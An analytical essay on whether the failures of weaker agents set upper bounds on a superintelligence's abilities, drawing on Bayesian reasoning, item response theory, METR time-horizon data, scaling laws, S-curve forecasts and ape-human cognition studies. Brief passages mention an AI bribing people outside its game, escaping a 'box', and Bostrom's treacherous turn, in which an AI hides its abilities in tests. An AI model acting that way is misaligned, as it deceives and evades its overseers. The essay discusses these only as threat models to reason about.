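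Even the bound on tic-tac-toe depends on the agent staying within the game. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. An evolutionary algorithm once did something like the first step when it was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit and instead produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. It is possible to check every way to win by legal moves, but not every way to make the other player lose, since those include bribery and drugs. So anyone who relies on an upper bound for a closed task has to make sure that the agent cannot act outside it.

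A domain can also be too large to search without rewarding a better searcher. A typical modern encryption key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take about eleven trillion years, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. As far as anybody knows, no shortcut exists for the best ciphers, but nobody has proved this. Such a cipher arguably meets both conditions for a rich domain, yet a superintelligence might have no better way to break it than people have. (It might steal the key, of course.)

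Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* avoids this by counting a domain as rich if more computing power would improve on the best solution so far. It gives the example of a peak surrounded by completely flat ground, which no feasible search could find, and says that an advanced agent might do no better there than a human. This test is closer to what people want to know about superintelligence. But whether more computing power would help is usually the point in dispute, so nobody can assume that a domain passes.

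### What a stronger agent inherits

Premise 1 is true by definition for an agent that can do everything the weaker one can, but a real AI system may not be such an agent. According to *Advanced agent properties*, being *efficient* relative to human civilisation is enough, though not necessary, for an AI to have all human abilities. Efficient here means roughly that the AI never makes a mistake people could predict. Such an AI could use at least any tactic a human can think of. A superintelligence that beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks comes close to this, but it may still do worse than people on a few. For example, superhuman Go programs have lost to humans who found their weak spots.

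A commenter on the Arbital page makes a similar criticism, that Yudkowsky seems to move between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. For the latter, a human success doesn't guarantee that the system can do the same, so it can't be relied on as a lower bound. This doesn't help the sceptic much, though. Human failures still set no upper bound, because a system that lacks some human strategies may have others that no human has thought of.

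People also tend to inflate lower bounds by leaving out the help the weaker agent had. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a forum post, accepts that no amount of intelligence overrides physics but argues that humans already do things that look like magic. Its examples are Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky was taken in Indonesia; Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who used only a phone to persuade two armed bank robbers to surrender; and the drug lord Joaquín “El Chapo” Guzmán, who ran his empire from prison. The post concludes that a far more intelligent AI could do even more surprising things, and that keeping one locked in a "box" is a bad idea.

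Readers criticized these examples in the comments. Rainbolt's video showed only his best guesses. If police had surrounded the bank robbers, the robbers had good reasons to surrender anyway. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was inside, and associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. The author conceded that an AI in a box wouldn't have money for bribes but didn't think this would matter much. It could matter a great deal, because Guzmán's success shows that a man with a loyal cartel and a lot of cash can have influence from prison. The lower bound therefore applies to an AI with comparable resources. We can infer little from it about an AI that has only a text channel, which might or might not succeed by other means.

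### How much a failure shows

In one way, Premise 2 overstates what failures show. The reasoning models tested at Apple made illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi even though the prompt included a strategy that works. So a failed attempt may show only that the agent couldn't carry out the strategy, not that the strategy was bad.

But the word "only" in the premise is also too strong. If a task is impossible, every attempt fails, so each failure is at least slight evidence that it might be. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the agent was to succeed if the task was possible. A thousand failed attempts by competent engineers to open a safe are some evidence that nobody can open it, but a thousand by toddlers are almost none. Failures can also help people find a theory. Nineteenth-century physicists arrived at the conservation of energy partly by taking seriously that nobody had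 built a perpetual motion machine, and the theory then ruled out machines that nobody had tried.

A failure therefore does not by itself establish an upper bound. It doesn't follow that there is no upper bound, or that failures are no evidence at all. *Advanced agent properties* says only that when an agent knows rules of a domain that we don't, this "may" imply that we "cannot readily put low upper bounds" on its success. That wording allows for high bounds, and for low ones that take some work to establish.

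### Whether the argument proves too much

The most serious objection is that the argument could be used to defend any claim about superhuman power. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence could stop a storm by reciting the right poem. Everybody who has tried this has failed, but they tried only the poems they could think of, and nobody can list all the poems that a superintelligence might write. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about persuasion or engineering seems to have to accept it about the weather too.

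*The Futility of Intelligence*, another forum post, makes the objection by replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in the claim that superhuman intelligence could use the Internet to gain physical manipulators. It asks whether the sentence then tells us any less. One commenter replies that "the cheetah will win the race because it is very fast" does explain something, since it rules out a head start or lazy competitors. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out the explanation that he just had a larger army. Another commenter answers that it's hard to measure a general's tactical ability except by seeing who wins, and that one in sixteen equally competent generals would win four even battles in a row by luck.

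An agent's intelligence can explain its victory if there is other evidence of that intelligence, such as good results in other contests. Without such evidence, or an account of how the agent would win, calling it intelligent adds little to a prediction that it will win.

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) gives the philosophical version of the objection, drawing on a debate about God. Some suffering seems to serve no greater good, and many philosophers infer that it probably doesn't, which counts against the existence of a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reject the inference, saying that humans understand too little to know what goods there might be, so God could have reasons that we can't see. Critics answer that this scepticism also applies to people's own moral decisions. Someone who accepts the scepticism and finds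 a badly injured child in the woods can't be sure that helping is right, because for all they know the suffering serves some greater good.

Danaher finds the same pattern in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well in tests until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If an AI can hide its abilities that well, perhaps Google's self-driving car is already hiding its own. Danaher suggests that a debate which takes this possibility seriously has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning it gives far too much weight to things that are merely possible. He doesn't dismiss the risk from AI, and he allows that the argument may instead be a reason for extreme caution.

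His argument has a similar structure, though he criticises an inference about whether an AI is safe and the argument about upper bounds concerns what an AI can do. In both cases, people want to infer from their observations that something isn't there, and someone answers that a much smarter agent could have options beyond their understanding. Here too, the scepticism can spread to other claims. If nobody can say anything about a superintelligence's strategies, nobody can say that they would work, and predictions of catastrophe are as baseless as reassurances.

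The reply is that the lack of an upper bound is not evidence of an ability. The argument shows that past failures to stop storms with poems don't settle whether a superintelligence could do it. But it gives no reason to think a superintelligence could, and there are excellent reasons to think otherwise, since a storm involves an enormous amount of energy and a voice hardly any. Both people who believe in some superhuman ability and people who deny it need evidence, which the argument doesn't provide.

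I think this reply saves the argument but also rules out much of what people would like to use it for. For example, a reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis, and complains that he overstates what intelligence alone can achieve. The fact that no human could do this doesn't refute the claim. But to make it believable, Yudkowsky would need to show that the video contains enough information to single out general relativity from a vast number of other hypotheses.

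At his best, Yudkowsky argues in this more demanding way. In *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, he supports his claims about what an AI could do with nanotechnology by citing detailed analyses of what physics allows, which he calls "physically attainable lower bounds". If those analyses are right, they show that certain machines are possible, but not how soon a particular AI could design and build them or how many experiments it would need.

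*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also separates questions about the agent from questions about physics. According to the book's online supplement, chapter 1 (*Humanity's Special Power*) covers whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get, and chapter 6 (*We'd Lose*) addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The separation makes sense because a mind could be far smarter than any human and still face a low ceiling at a particular task. People often argue that the practical ceiling on intelligence is well above the human level because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. This is evidence about speed, but it doesn't show how much extra speed helps with any given task.

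The book's main prediction, like the one about Deep Blue, is about the outcome rather than the moves. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says it is difficult to imagine what AI will be capable of in a few years, but that Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks the evidence its title calls for. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but it's fair to ask for evidence. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the outcome confidently without knowing the moves because they had built the program to win and had seen it beat strong players. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so confidence about that outcome needs other evidence, which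 the failures of weaker agents can't provide for either side.

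## Estimating a limit from failures and scores

Engineers who can't open a safe give better evidence than toddlers because they would probably have opened it if anyone could. Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence, turns this into a calculation. Call a task *feasible* if some agent could do it. Suppose each attempt at a feasible task succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. Attempts at an infeasible task always fail, so after *n* failures

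odds that the task is feasible = prior odds × (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Somebody who starts at even odds and takes *q* to be 1 per cent should put feasibility at about 0.7 per cent after 500 failures. If *q* is one in 100,000, which may still be too high for the toddlers, the same 500 failures lower the estimate only to 49.9 per cent.

In practice nobody knows *q*, and for some feasible tasks it is zero. A builder in the eleventh century could have tried 500 ways of cooling a house by machine with no chance of arriving at an air conditioner. Suppose that, if the task is feasible, there is a 30 per cent chance that *q* is zero and a 70 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent. After *n* failures, the prior odds that the task is feasible are multiplied by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99^*n*. This factor approaches 0.3 as failures accumulate, but never falls below it.

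| Failures | *q* = 1% | *q* = 1%, with a 30% chance that the task is out of reach | *q* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 36% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 23% | 49.9% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 23% | 49% |

On these assumptions, no number of failures brings the probability of feasibility below about 23 per cent. For someone who started at 90 per cent, the floor is 73 per cent. A sceptic who wants a lower figure has to argue that the 30 per cent is too high. More failures won't support that argument, but success at slightly easier tasks might. If the engineers have opened every other safe by the same maker, this one, if it can be opened at all, is unlikely to be wholly beyond them.

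The 30 per cent is only an illustration, but AI tests show something similar. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs each model about six times on each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always failed at around a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Experts can do these tasks, so they are feasible. If GPT-5 has failed six times at one of them, the task is almost certainly one that it always fails, and a hundred more failures would add almost no information.

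### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Bayes' rule as used here treats feasibility as a yes-or-no matter. To say something about a particular stronger agent, we also need to know how its chance of success compares with the weaker agent's. Educational testers have a standard tool for such comparisons called item response theory, which places students and exam questions on the same scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

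*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is a slope. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. The larger *a* is, the more sharply the chance rises around that point. Given many students and many questions, a statistician can estimate all these numbers together.

This works badly for a question that every tested agent gets wrong. Suppose *a* = 1 and weaker agents with *θ* = 0 fail 50 times out of 50. If *b* were below about 2.8, 50 straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so *b* is at least about 2.8 at the 95 per cent confidence level. But a difficulty of 10 or 1,000 fits the data even better. A stronger agent with *θ* = 6 would succeed 96 per cent of the time if *b* is 2.8 and 2 per cent of the time if *b* is 10, and the 50 failures are compatible with both.

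More failures raise the lower bound on *b* only slowly. Each tenfold increase in their number adds about 2.3, so raising the bound to 10 would take roughly 66,000 independent failures. That many would be good evidence that the agent with *θ* = 6 would nearly always fail too. The model therefore allows an inference from weak agents to a strong one, but the inference requires knowing the slope *a* and how far apart the agents are on the scale. Nobody knows that distance for a superintelligence. If *a* is 0.5 instead of 1, the 50 failures put *b* at 5.6 or more, and a question that everyone fails gives no information about *a*.

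The formula also assumes that a single number describes an agent's ability. Kandula, the elephant who rolled a cube under the fruit but never reached for it with a stick, would have been hard to place on such a scale. When the stronger agent is of a different kind from the weaker one, the order of difficulty of two tasks may well be reversed for it.

METR's time horizon applies this theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Instead of estimating a task's difficulty separately, METR uses the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. This helps here because a task that every AI model fails still has a human time, so its difficulty no longer depends on the failures alone. But human times are scarce for the longest tasks, where they matter most, and don't exist for tasks that no human has done. In the enlarged task set described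 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in time horizons could speed up or slow down even if the underlying ability grew at a constant pace.

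### Reading a ceiling off a curve

When scores rise over time, people can try to estimate a ceiling from the shape of the rise. The usual choice is an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then flattens. Ord gives the equation for the commonest type, the logistic curve, in which the quantity *A* grows at the rate

*kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

The first term alone would make *A* grow exponentially forever, but the second slows growth and stops it at the ceiling *K*. When *A* is small, the second term is tiny, so the ceiling barely affects the early part of the curve. The table compares two logistic curves with the same initial growth rate (*k* = 1) and ceilings of 100 and 1,000. The curve with the higher ceiling reaches its midpoint about 2.3 time units later.

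| Time, relative to the lower curve's midpoint | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.6% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 50 | 91 | 82% |
| +4 | 98 | 845 | more than eightfold |

Someone who stops measuring four units before the midpoint would have to distinguish curves that differ by less than 2 per cent. Measurements of AI ability are much less precise than that. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's 95 per cent confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate, even after METR had enlarged its set of tasks. With a single measurement that rough, no one could distinguish the two curves even at the midpoint. METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its own data for much the same reason, saying that small differences in data from only the left side of the curve lead to wildly different estimated ceilings.

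### The constant in scaling laws

Language models do have one well-studied curve with a limit written into it. A model in training assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

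*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. As *N* and *D* grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches the constant *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69, which is the loss of someone who has to choose between five or six equally likely tokens every time. They interpreted it as the irreducible error in text, meaning the part of what people write that no predictor could foresee.

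Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from one of the original figures and confirmed that the intervals were too narrow. Its interval for the exponent that determines how to divide computing power between *N* and *D* was more than forty times as wide as the published one, although the central estimate hardly changed.

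Besiroglu and colleagues' fit put *E* at about 1.82, only 8 per cent higher than the original estimate. Chinchilla, the main model of the 2022 paper, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original formula puts its loss about 0.25 above the floor, and the new one puts it about 0.16 above. Refitting the same experiments therefore cut the estimated room for improvement by more than a third.

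*E* limits how well a model can predict a certain body of text, so even its correct value would not be a ceiling on what language models can do. Most of that limit comes from trivia, such as which of several synonyms an author picked, and an important skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of calculation, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1 per cent probability to giving it 99 per cent. The average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A model could therefore have a loss extremely close to *E* and still lack the skill, or gain the skill without a visible change in the loss.

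A model's prediction score is also a poor guide to the limits of its ability, because a model that expects a better proof than the one the author wrote gets a worse score. Developers later train their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where matching human text no longer matters, and *E* has no bearing on how far that training can improve them. The formula also can't separate text that is unpredictable for any predictor from patterns that this type of model fails to learn, so a different type might have a lower floor.

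The formula has worked well when used as intended. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note cases where simple ones fail. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough computing power, the constant dominates the other terms and the formula no longer helps in deciding how to train a model.

### S-curves fitted to time horizons

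METR's chart shows time horizons growing exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the data support a plateau about equally well. The paper fits a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's midpoint falls on 6 June 2025, so on this reading growth had already begun to slow.

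A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint, and METR gives it a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 has to level off below about four and a half hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, was slightly above this implied ceiling. The estimate is quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is too wide to show whether the model exceeded the ceiling.

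The next models settled the question by exceeding the implied ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and in May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These figures are rough. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. But even a 20 per cent reduction would leave Opus 4.6 at about twice the implied ceiling.

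The fit probably went wrong because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm. An error of ten minutes then counts the same for GPT-2, which could only do tasks of a few seconds, as for GPT-5, so the last few models determine nearly the whole curve. Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but METR's curve was not fitted to minimise that error, and both curves were tested on the data they were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

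They also propose a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason in writing. They prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints grows roughly exponentially for a while and flattens after the last midpoint. This would explain how progress could look smooth while each technology behind it leveled off. They estimate the midpoint for basic ability at November 2024 and the one for reasoning at June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the readings from that spring couldn't be used to tell which was more accurate.

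However, the plateau in this model is an assumption, because both components are S-curves by construction and the model has no term for a third technology not yet invented. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the question of whether to expect another breakthrough to people who know the field.

Evidence since July has mostly gone against a general plateau. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

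METR had also examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

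None of these results is a clean test of the two-part model, since they come from other tasks or a single company. Some evidence suggests that progress is slower in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast about all work, but slow growth doesn't show that there is a limit.

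The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits an item response model to METR's results with four trends in ability over time, one of which levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. A straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in time horizons, reaches one-month tasks around September 2028. A trend that curves upwards reaches them around November 2027, and the one that levels off almost never reaches them. The post also tries a trend that rises to infinity at some date. The estimate of that date barely moves from the initial guess, so the data contain practically no information about it.

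A better way to compare curves is to see how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. This partly supports Ge and colleagues, who also think that reasoning revived progress, but there was no sign yet of the slowdown.

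*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses their first curve as its main example of calling a plateau too early. It also cites repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such calls are wrong. For a trend that nobody understands, the post recommends assuming that it will last about as long as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this gives it another seven years or so, and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, the chance of its ending within two years is about half.

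### Life expectancy and chess

Demographers made similar attempts long before anyone plotted time horizons. In 1928, when life expectancy in the United States was about 57 years, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate he thought possible at each age and used these rates to calculate a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had passed that figure in 1921, but Dublin didn't have their data.

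*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) collected many such ceilings and found that the record had passed them, on average, about five years after publication. It also showed that women's life expectancy in the leading country rose steadily by nearly two and a half years per decade, from 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. Dublin reasoned carefully from the medicine of his day and explicitly set aside radical innovations. Antibiotics then came into use, and later doctors got much better at treating heart disease in old people. His figure was an estimate of what 1920s medicine could achieve, and may have been a decent one for the United States.

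The straight-line trend may not have been reliable either. It would have put record life expectancy at nearly 90 by 2020, but the actual figure was about 88. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. Unlike Dublin's ceiling, one estimated today could therefore be based on a visible slowdown, although a treatment that slowed ageing itself could still raise life expectancy above it.

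*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) gives a better reason to expect a limit, which is that a player's errors can't be smaller than zero. The paper uses a chess program, Rybka, to measure how much players at each level lose through inferior moves. Players with higher Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) make smaller errors, and extending this relation from human games to errorless play gives a rating of roughly 3,600. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Under the Elo system, which predicts results with the same formula as item response theory, a player rated 700 points above an opponent should score about 98 per cent.

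That estimate is definite and fairly plausible, but it depends on Rybka. A move counts as errorless if Rybka can't find a better one, and newer programs beat Rybka easily, so it must have missed some errors. The estimate also takes a trend found among players rated up to about 2,700 and extends it another 900 points, where there is no data. Some rating lists for chess programs now go above 3,600, but those ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable with human ratings and don't refute the estimate. Nobody can check it directly, because chess, unlike tic-tac-toe, is far too large to solve.

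### When a fitted ceiling holds

Estimates of this kind are reasonable when the process that produced the old data will also produce the new cases. Aircraft speed records were set with several generations of engine, and each generation improved quickly and then levelled off. An engineer who fitted a curve to propeller-age records could have made a good forecast for propeller planes, but the same curve would have been a very bad forecast for aircraft in general. An epidemic is the textbook example of an S-curve because the same disease keeps spreading through the same population. Even then, the best estimate of the ceiling comes from counting the people who can still catch the disease rather than from the early cases.

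The data must also already show a bend larger than the measurement error. The two curves in the table are easy to tell apart soon after the lower one passes its midpoint. Ge and colleagues did find a bend, but it rested on a handful of models with very uncertain time horizons, and it disappeared when the next results came in. A forecaster can partly guard against this by fitting the curve without the latest data and checking whether it predicts them. A commenter on the forum post *All exponentials are eventually s-curves* adds that a forecaster needs a principled reason for where they place the limit, and that attempts to date a bend are usually far off. A reply argues that a model with a bend is still better than one without, since the bend will come at some point.

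Men's sprinting arguably meets both conditions, so it is sensible to forecast that the best man of the next decade will run close to Bolt's record. AI developers can get a fairly reliable forecast from a scaling law if they train a somewhat larger model of the same type on the same kind of text. If they change the type of model, the training method or the tools the model can use, the old curve describes a different process. Getting from today's systems to a superintelligence would probably take several such changes.

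## Whether the step from apes to humans is a precedent

A curve fitted to old agents is a poor guide to a new kind of agent, so people who argue about superintelligence often turn to a case where one did appear. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six million years ago. Someone who listed everything those apes couldn't do would have included making fire, growing food and talking. Nothing on the list would have suggested that one line of their descendants would land on the Moon while the other still lived in the forest. The argument is that human failures may be as poor a guide to a superintelligence as the apes' failures were to humans.

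The modest version of this argument uses the apes only as a counterexample to the rule that whatever stops a weaker agent will stop a stronger one. The ambitious version is a forecast that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to apes. The forecast needs several assumptions:

- Animals, humans and machines all have a place on one scale of ability.
- The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be similar in kind to the gap between apes and humans.
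- Greater intelligence caused the difference between apes and humans.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, they should do better at every sort of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Some tasks were physical and involved space, quantities and causes, such as telling from a noise where the experimenter had put a reward. The others were social and involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do ("theory of mind").

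| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Using a stick to get a reward (one of the causality tasks) | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
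| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, which let children absorb what their group already knows. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. The chimpanzees did better on the stick task, so a forecaster who relied on that task alone would have wrongly expected chimpanzees to be the species that developed advanced technology such as rockets.

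The tie on causality depends on the stick task, which had only one trial. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's minds as a special case. Participants could also score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but on only two of the six social ones, and lucky guesses tend to hide differences in skill. Much of the social gap comes from the three social learning trials. Without them, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

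All the experimenters were human, which might also have put the apes at a disadvantage, much as using sticks did with the elephants. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that this matters, and that the children were shyer in the tests than the apes. Other researchers got similar results with bonobos, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. But *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* (de Saint-Laurent, 2015) argues that an earlier book by Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers behind the 2007 study, understated the social skills of other apes.

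The biggest limitation for the argument from precedent is the children's age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes and may take longer to develop fully. A tie at that age therefore can't show that adult humans owe their lead at physical tasks to culture.

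### Brains and culture

Fossils give better evidence for the importance of culture. According to *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, people had brains similar to ours in size and shape at least 100,000 years ago. Humans have lived without farming, metal or writing for nearly all of the time since, so a bigger brain doesn't explain how they got from stone tools to the Moon.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans gained it through knowledge and tools. In their view, modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They see AI as another such tool, so they don't think it makes sense to call AI more intelligent than people who use it. They expect machines to far outperform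 humans in relatively few real-world tasks, such as those that need superhuman speed, partly because they think humans are already close to the lowest error rate possible in some areas.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies by asking how humans developed technology, if not through intelligence. This is a good question, because chimpanzees have had just as much time and have built nothing comparable. Culture can explain why people today can do more than people 100,000 years ago, but not, by itself, why humans have such a culture and chimpanzees don't.

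The original difference between apes and humans may have been quite small. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis, which starts from how slowly human babies learn to move. A young chimpanzee can explore alone, but a human baby is alert for months before it can crawl, so it spends that time watching its caregivers. According to the hypothesis, these habits of attention persist into later life. If Kliesch is right, humans owe part of their talent for culture to being helpless as babies, which is hard to describe as a higher level of intelligence.

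*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. Every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the people, so the claim that AI won't surpass them is true almost by definition. Chess illustrates the problem, because the human in a human-program team no longer adds anything, although such teams once had a reputation for beating programs alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein structures, where human efforts stalled at around 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. But people built and use AlphaFold, so either side can cite it as evidence.

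If culture made most of the difference between apes and humans, the ambitious version of the argument is weaker, because a more intelligent machine need not produce another step of that size. But the modest version is stronger. People 100,000 years ago failed at nearly everything that modern technology makes possible, and their descendants succeeded with much the same brains. So an agent's failures can be a poor guide to what a later agent can do, even when the later agent has no more natural ability.

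### The ladder of intelligence

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that there is no single scale of intelligence. People tend to picture intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius, with plenty of room beyond for machines. Kelly compares this to the old belief that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. A squirrel can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. If there is no single scale, there is no next step above humans, and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

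Tests on animals partly support him. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so neither species does better overall. Ravens, whose brains weigh around 15 grams, seem to do about as well as great apes on similar tests.

But one agent can be better than another without a single scale of intelligence, if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that abilities with many dimensions can still be correlated, and that anybody reading the essay is smarter than a mouse. The definition of superintelligence used here is also based on tasks, since the system has to beat large groups of experts at virtually all of them. Kelly's objection works better against systems that are brilliant in a few areas and poor elsewhere, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant"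 AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

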